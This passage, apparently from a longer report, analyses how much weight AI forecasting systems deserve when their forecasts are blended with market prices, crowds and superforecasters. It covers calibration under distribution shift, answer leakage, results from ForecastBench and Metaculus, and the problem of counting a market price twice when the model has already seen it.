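The weight is positive if outcomes tend to fall on the same side of the prior as the view. Randomness in the outcomes averages out, since neither the view nor the prior could have predicted it. The formula also accounts for errors that the view shares with the prior, which omega cannot do. The measured weight can be used directly as a confidence on Idzorek's scale, so a weight of 0.2 is a confidence of 20%.

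It also works for returns, but it still needs data. In the share example, with an omega of 16 and a correct weight of 0.2, it would take about 2,000 independent yearly forecasts to reduce the estimate's standard error to 0.1.

Tiwari and colleagues also tested how well past results and stated confidence could each identify the questions on which a model would beat the existing forecast. Past results had an AUC of 0.681. The model's stated confidence had an AUC between 0.463 and 0.501, no better than guessing. Their system leaves the existing forecast unchanged until it has 150 resolved questions.

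### When the record no longer applies

All of these corrections assume that new questions resemble past ones. Conformal prediction formally requires exchangeability, which means that shuffling past and future cases together would not change their joint distribution. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (a 2026 survey and study) adds that the need for recalibration depends on the model and the dataset.

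Dai and colleagues fitted their corrections on Metaculus and Polymarket questions, then tested them on 3,208 questions from Kalshi. Platt scaling raised Qwen3-32B's calibration error from 0.097 to 0.148, and isotonic regression raised it to 0.141. The Beta-Bernoulli calibrator lowered it to 0.059. The two standard methods probably did worse because they had learned to lower forecasts, since most of the original test questions resolved "no", and "no" seems to have been less common on Kalshi. The Beta-Bernoulli calibrator takes the questions as input, so it could adjust to the new ones.

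A modest number of labelled answers can recalibrate confidence on a new subject. *Pinocchio* (2026), a method that estimates the uncertainty of other models' answers, had a calibration error of 0.271 on subjects missing from its training. Platt scaling with about 100 labelled answers from the new subject reduced this to 0.050. The scaling did not restore the method's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, which had also declined.

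Changing the model can also invalidate the record. Yuan and colleagues took a Platt coefficient from another forecasting system, the AIA Forecaster, and applied it to their GPT-5.1 forecaster, which made the Brier score 1.7% worse. Providers may replace a model several times a year, before many of its longer-term forecasts have resolved. The rolling correction in the electricity study suits gradual change, because recent errors were a better guide in that study than a fixed set of older ones. But just after a model is replaced, the recent errors come from the old version and may not apply to the new one.

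Running the new model on old questions is the obvious remedy, but the answers may have leaked to it. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, distinguish two kinds of leak. The inputs can include later information, such as a search result published after the forecast date, or the training data can include the outcomes.

Even a small leak can ruin an estimate of omega. In the share example, a true omega of 16 gives a mean squared error of 416 against actual returns. If the model has memorized the exact return in 4 of every 100 cases, the error drops to 399. Subtracting the 400 then gives an omega slightly below zero, so the view would get full weight instead of 0.2. Models are also likely to state the most confidence in outcomes they have memorized, so a leak can make stated confidence appear to rank forecasts well when it would not in live use.

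Filters reduce leaks of later information in search results, but the audit in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* still flagged 1.5% of the results retained after four layers of filtering. A model's memory is harder to filter, but researchers can test for it. *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) compares two models with different training cut-offs and builds a portfolio only from the currency returns that the model has memorised, as a benchmark for its real forecasts. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) tests separately whether a model has memorised a period and whether that memory affects its forecasts.

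The safest record consists of forecasts that the user stored before the outcomes were known. It grows slowly, and questions that resolve within days or weeks add to it fastest. But a record of short-term forecasts may not show how large the model's errors will be a year ahead.

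## How much weight do AI forecasts earn against market prices and crowds?

Prediction markets are a good place to fit the weight to outcomes instead of relying on stated confidence, because every question comes with a strong prior, the market price, and many resolve within weeks.

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) measured in *AIA Forecaster* how much weight forecasts earn from a system they built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten AI agents separately search the news on each question and give a probability. A supervisor agent looks for disagreements among the ten and searches further to settle them. Platt scaling then pushes the combined forecast away from 50%, because the agents tend to be too cautious.

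The main test used 322 questions about politics, economics and technology from actively traded markets that closed in April and May 2025. The system forecast each question as of five dates, making 1,610 forecasts. A smaller test used 76 market questions from ForecastBench. For each set, Alur and colleagues found the weight between 0 and 1 that gave the blend of AI forecast and market price the lowest Brier score. They then scored the blend on each question using a weight fitted to the other questions.

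| | Price alone | AI alone | Weight on the AI (95% interval) | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actively traded markets | 0.111 | 0.126 | 0.33 (0.12–0.47) | 0.106 |
| ForecastBench market questions | 0.097 | 0.075 | 0.87 (0.42–1.00) | 0.079 |

On the actively traded markets, the AI was less accurate than the price but still received a third of the weight, and the blend was more accurate than either. On ForecastBench, the AI was more accurate than the price, and blending did not help. With only 76 questions, errors in the fitted weight reduced accuracy more than blending improved it.

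Rewriting Tiwari and colleagues' formula for the best weight in terms of Brier scores shows why a worse forecast can improve a better one. If A and M are the Brier scores of the AI and the market, and D is the average squared gap between their forecasts, a blend with weight w on the AI has a Brier score of

wA + (1 − w)M − w(1 − w)D

The first two terms are the weighted average of the two scores. The last is a bonus for disagreement, because errors that differ partly cancel out. The score is lowest when

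w = 1/2 − (A − M)/(2D)

The AI therefore gets some weight whenever its deficit, A − M, is smaller than D. In the main test, a weight of 0.33 implies a D of about 0.045, so the AI's forecast and the market price typically differed by about 21 percentage points. Substituting this D into the first formula gives a blended score of 0.106, which matches the table.

Suppose two AI systems both score 0.12 on questions where the market price scores 0.10. If the first typically differs from the price by 20 points, D is 0.04 and its weight is 0.25. If the second typically differs by 10 points, D is 0.01 and the formula gives −0.5, so it gets no weight. Although the two are equally accurate, only the first adds information that the price doesn't already reflect.

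The weight of 0.33 is less certain than it would be if the 1,610 forecasts were independent, because the five forecasts of each event share one outcome and all the events ended within the same seven weeks. If the resampling used to compute the interval of 0.12 to 0.47 treated those five forecasts as independent, the interval is too narrow.

Alur and colleagues also ran the system on markets that were still open, where answers could not have leaked. On the 64 markets that closed by the end of the test, the system scored 0.100 and the market price scored 0.111, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Without its news search, the system scored 0.361, far worse than answering 50% every time. A fitted weight therefore applies to the whole system, including its search tool.

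### A revision counts only if the supervisor is sure

Stated confidence plays one small part in the system. After its extra searches, the supervisor revises the forecast and rates its confidence that the revision is in the right direction as high, medium or low. A high-confidence revision replaces the average of the ten agents' forecasts, and the system discards any other revision, so the revision effectively gets a weight of 1 or 0.

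On 498 ForecastBench questions, this lowered the Brier score from 0.1140 for the simple average to 0.1125, or by 1.3%. The gain is small compared with the noise in these tests. Alur and colleagues report the score of a single, unaveraged forecast twice, as 0.1182 in one comparison and 0.1199 in another, and that difference is larger than the supervisor's improvement. (A single forecast is noisier than an average of ten, so the improvement could still be real.)

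The result also combines the effect of the confidence rule with that of the new searches. Alur and colleagues would need to compare this supervisor with one that accepts every revision to separate the two effects. Supervisors that did not run their own searches scored worse than the simple average, partly because they gave outlying forecasts too much attention. In preliminary tests, *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* found that a similar supervisor did worse than the average even with searches.

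Confidence about direction is also an odd basis for a weight. If the average forecast is 60% and the true chance is 70%, the supervisor could correctly report high confidence that the forecast should rise, but accepting its revision to 95% in full would increase the error from 10 to 25 percentage points.

### Parity with the best human forecasters

A prior can come from market prices or from the judgement of skilled forecasters, and AI systems now do about as well as the best of these forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. Several systems were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from the superforecasters' median forecast. The leading system, from Cassi AI, was also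 the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

The evidence that AI systems match superforecasters is a failure to find a difference in accuracy. For Cassi's system, the test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41, a result that would also be common if one side were slightly better. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment between different sets of questions. It planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

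Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems kept improving while the human forecasts stayed fixed. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the answer, but its objections are specific. The superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, although research on forecasting tournaments shows that teams do better. Some of the market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, depend mostly on looking up data. Good Judgment also notes that the forecasts of one earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a 0.994 correlation with the market prices it had been shown.

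With a correlation that high, prices and forecasts disagree too little for blending to help much. If both have the same average and a standard deviation of 35 points, they typically differ by less than 4 points. D is then about 0.0015, and the disagreement bonus is at most a quarter of that.

Metaculus runs a tournament that avoids several of these problems. Each season, ten professional forecasters answer new questions and can see and discuss one another's forecasts. The AI systems, which Metaculus calls bots, can't see the professionals' forecasts, so they can't copy them. Metaculus picks the ten best bots using a separate set of questions, then compares their combined forecast with the professionals' combined forecast. For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bots' probability for the actual outcome divided by the professionals' probability for it.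 A score of zero is a tie, and −20 means the bots' probability was about 18% lower than the professionals'.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals were still ahead in the summer, but with a p-value of 0.935 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). That implies a standard error of about 3 points, so the result is compatible with a true lead of 6 points for either team. Individual professionals have kept more of an edge, since four of the ten beat every bot, down from nine in the spring.

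Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. In August 2026, he judged in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that they had come close (de Neufville, 2026). At the time, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Summer 2026 Metaculus Cup.

When two forecasts have equal Brier scores, A − M is zero and each should get half the weight, whatever the size of D. A user who has both a good AI system and a team of professionals should therefore average their forecasts, and the average will score better than either if the two often disagree.

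Equal weights make sense only for forecasters of similar quality. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08, far below the −0.26 scored by the team of ten bots that Metaculus had selected by their track records.

### Do AI forecasters beat the price?

The ForecastBench market questions come with a price, so entrants can also be judged on whether they improved on it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) covers 527 entries as of August 11, 2026. For each entry, Dominus subtracted the market's Brier score from the entry's score on the same questions, then resampled the questions to test whether the difference could be due to chance. Dominus found that 442 entries did significantly worse than the price they were shown, and that none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

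That description of the 442 is not quite right, because entrants saw the price from ten days before the forecast was due, but the benchmark scores them against the price on the due date. On 3,175 questions for which Dominus had both prices, the older price had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the newer one 0.0767. An entrant that copied the price it was shown would have scored 0.0076 worse than the benchmark's price, and could have been counted among the 442.

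Dominus also compares 273 published leaderboard entries with the scores from copying each price. Copying the due-date price would have scored at least as well as 239 of them, and copying the older price that entrants were shown would have scored at least as well as 204. Entrants therefore did less badly against the older price than the headline result suggests, though most still failed to beat it.

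The due-date price is the more useful comparison for someone who wants to blend an AI forecast with a market price. They can look up today's price when they ask for the forecast, so they have no reason to use one from ten days ago as the prior. Many of the systems can also search for recent news, so they can use information that came out after the older price was recorded.

The claim that nobody beat the price depends on how one handles the number of tests. With 527 entries, some will look good by luck, so a correction is needed. But it also makes the best entries pay for hundreds of weak ones that had no chance of winning. Without the correction, two results stand out:

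- Cassi's system had a Brier score 0.022 lower than the due-date price, with a p-value of 0.004.
- The superforecasters' median was 0.017 lower, with a p-value of 0.017.

Dominus argues that these two can fairly be read without correction because other people had already singled them out. That is true of the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human reference from the start, but the argument fails for Cassi's system, which the Forecasting Research Institute named because it topped a leaderboard based on much the same data. The top entry in a large field usually owes part of its lead to luck, so 0.004 makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The superforecasters' result doesn't have this problem, but it comes from only 57 questions.

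A forecast can deserve some weight even if it is clearly less accurate than the market price. Alur and colleagues' system was less accurate than the price on actively traded markets and still earned a third of the weight. Dominus would need to calculate D for each of the 442 entries, or fit the weights directly, to find out how much weight the entries deserved.

Many AI forecasts would probably earn little weight because of the questions on the benchmark. Half of the market questions had a price within 5 points of 0% or 100%. When the price is 2% and the event doesn't happen, a better forecast gains almost nothing, while a cautious forecast of 10% scores worse than the market. Dominus finds that the average entrant compares best with the market when the price is near 50%. A single weight for all questions may therefore be too low for those priced near 50% and too high for those priced near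 0% or 100%.

Bookmakers' odds are hard to beat too. Four leading AI models forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 football World Cup, and none had a better Brier score than the betting market. The models chose the same most likely result in 92% of matches, so averaging their forecasts would have added little.

### Counting the price twice

Most of these AI systems were given a price or crowd forecast before they made their own, which changes what the weight means. Suppose a market price is 60% and a model's own evidence supports 80%. Without the price, the model forecasts 80%, and a user who gives that forecast a weight of one third gets a combined forecast of 66.7%.

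If the model has seen the price, it may blend the price with its own estimate and report 66%. This moves 6 of the 20 points from the price to its own estimate, so the model has given its evidence a weight of 0.3. A user who then gives the report the same weight of one third moves only 2 points from the price, to 62%. The model's evidence ends up with a weight of 0.3 × 1/3, or one tenth, and the price with nine tenths.

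The user can't see this happening, because a report of 66% looks the same whether the model had strong evidence and deferred to the market or had weak evidence and ignored the market. Unlike ordinary overconfidence, this error leaves the final estimate too close to the prior. In Black-Litterman terms, the view shares the prior's errors.

Human forecasters also use market prices. The superforecasters on ForecastBench saw them, and Dominus quotes one who wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Blending that forecast with the price again would add no information.

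Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Future Language*, tested how a model uses a market price it can see. They gave GPT-5.1 questions from 856 markets on whether a company would use a particular word in its next earnings call, where managers discuss results with investors. Each forecast dates from a week before the call. The model could read recent news and the previous call's transcript, and in some runs it also saw the market price.

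| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Model with no documents or price | 0.264 |
| Model with news and transcript | 0.199 |
| The same, with the price listed as one more fact | 0.167 |
| The same, with an instruction to treat the price as a prior and revise it | 0.147 |
| Price alone | 0.140 |
| Blend of 70% price and 30% the model's revised prior | 0.139 |

The model received the same information in the third and fourth rows, but changing the prompt's wording lowered its Brier score by 0.020. The prompt evidently affects how much weight the model gives the price internally. If a user fits an outside weight with one prompt and then rewrites the prompt, the total weight on the model's evidence changes even though the outside weight does not.

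With either prompt, the model's forecasts scored worse than the market price. The final blend beat the price by only 0.001. A rough calculation that treats the 856 markets as independent puts the standard error of that difference at about 0.001 too. The markets came from only 70 earnings calls, so the true standard error is probably higher. Kim and colleagues' blend is therefore weak evidence that a model's revisions add information to a price it was given. A stronger test would also blend the price with the forecast the model made without it.

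They also looked at the 70 markets where the model and the price were on opposite sides of 50%. When the price was between 50% and 70%, the model's forecast was better in 22 of 38 markets. In the other markets, it was better in only 6 of 32. This fits Dominus's finding that forecasters do best relative to the market on open questions, though 22 is close to the 19 expected by chance.

Double counting also casts doubt on the weight of 0.87 that Alur and colleagues found on ForecastBench. On those 76 questions, their system scored 0.085 without seeing the market price and 0.075 with it. The forecast given the 0.87 weight scored 0.075, so it probably already included the price. Alur and colleagues conclude that the market price adds no signal to their system's forecasts. A more cautious reading is that the price adds nothing the second time it is used, after improving the score by 0.010 the first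 time.

### Models that see the market

The same problem affects Prophet Arena, a benchmark that gives every model the same news and current prices from the exchange Kalshi. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 1,367 events, about three quarters of them in sports. GPT-5 had the best Brier score of the five models the paper highlights, 0.184 against 0.187 for the market, with overlapping error margins. GPT-5's forecasts generally followed the price, so D was probably small and blending them with the price again would gain little, even though near-equal scores would normally mean a weight of about one half.

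On average, the models did almost as well with prices alone as with prices and news. When their forecasts differed from the price, they often gave lower probabilities to outcomes that market prices implied were nearly certain. These differences may reflect a tendency to hedge more than new evidence.

Yang and colleagues also calculated the return from betting one dollar on each market according to the model's forecasts. Bets based on GPT-5's forecasts returned 94 cents per dollar. This is a harsher test than the Brier score, where a model can score well by repeating a good price, because a bettor profits only by being right where the price is wrong.

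Several models forecast more accurately than the market when the outcome was still a long way off, but in the last hours market prices reflected news faster and became more accurate than the models. A user with enough data should therefore fit separate weights for long and short horizons.

The system in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, by the computer scientist Kevin Murphy, starts from the crowd's forecast and revises it as it searches. On 200 ForecastBench market questions, its results are equivalent to a Brier score of 0.026, against 0.034 for the crowd. The difference was not statistically significant, and all of it came from one of the two question sets. On the other set, the system and the crowd were almost exactly level. The system significantly beat its baseline overall, but mainly on questions about data series, where the prior was a base rate and much easier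 to improve on.

One way to avoid double counting is to hide the price from the model and do all the blending outside it, but prices are hard to hide. Alur and colleagues blocked the websites of the largest prediction markets in their runs without prices, yet news articles often quote betting odds. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system forecast the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions about as well as the market did. The system's explanations showed that it had relied heavily on market-based trackers.

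The alternative is to show the model the price and then fit the outside weight to forecasts made that way. The fitted weight then accounts for any blending the model has already done, and it may need to be greater than 1. In the example with a price of 60% and a report of 66%, giving the model's evidence its proper weight of one third requires a weight of 1.11 on the report, which brings the estimate back to 66.7%. A rule that limits the weight to between 0 and 1, like the one Alur and colleagues used, can't make that correction.
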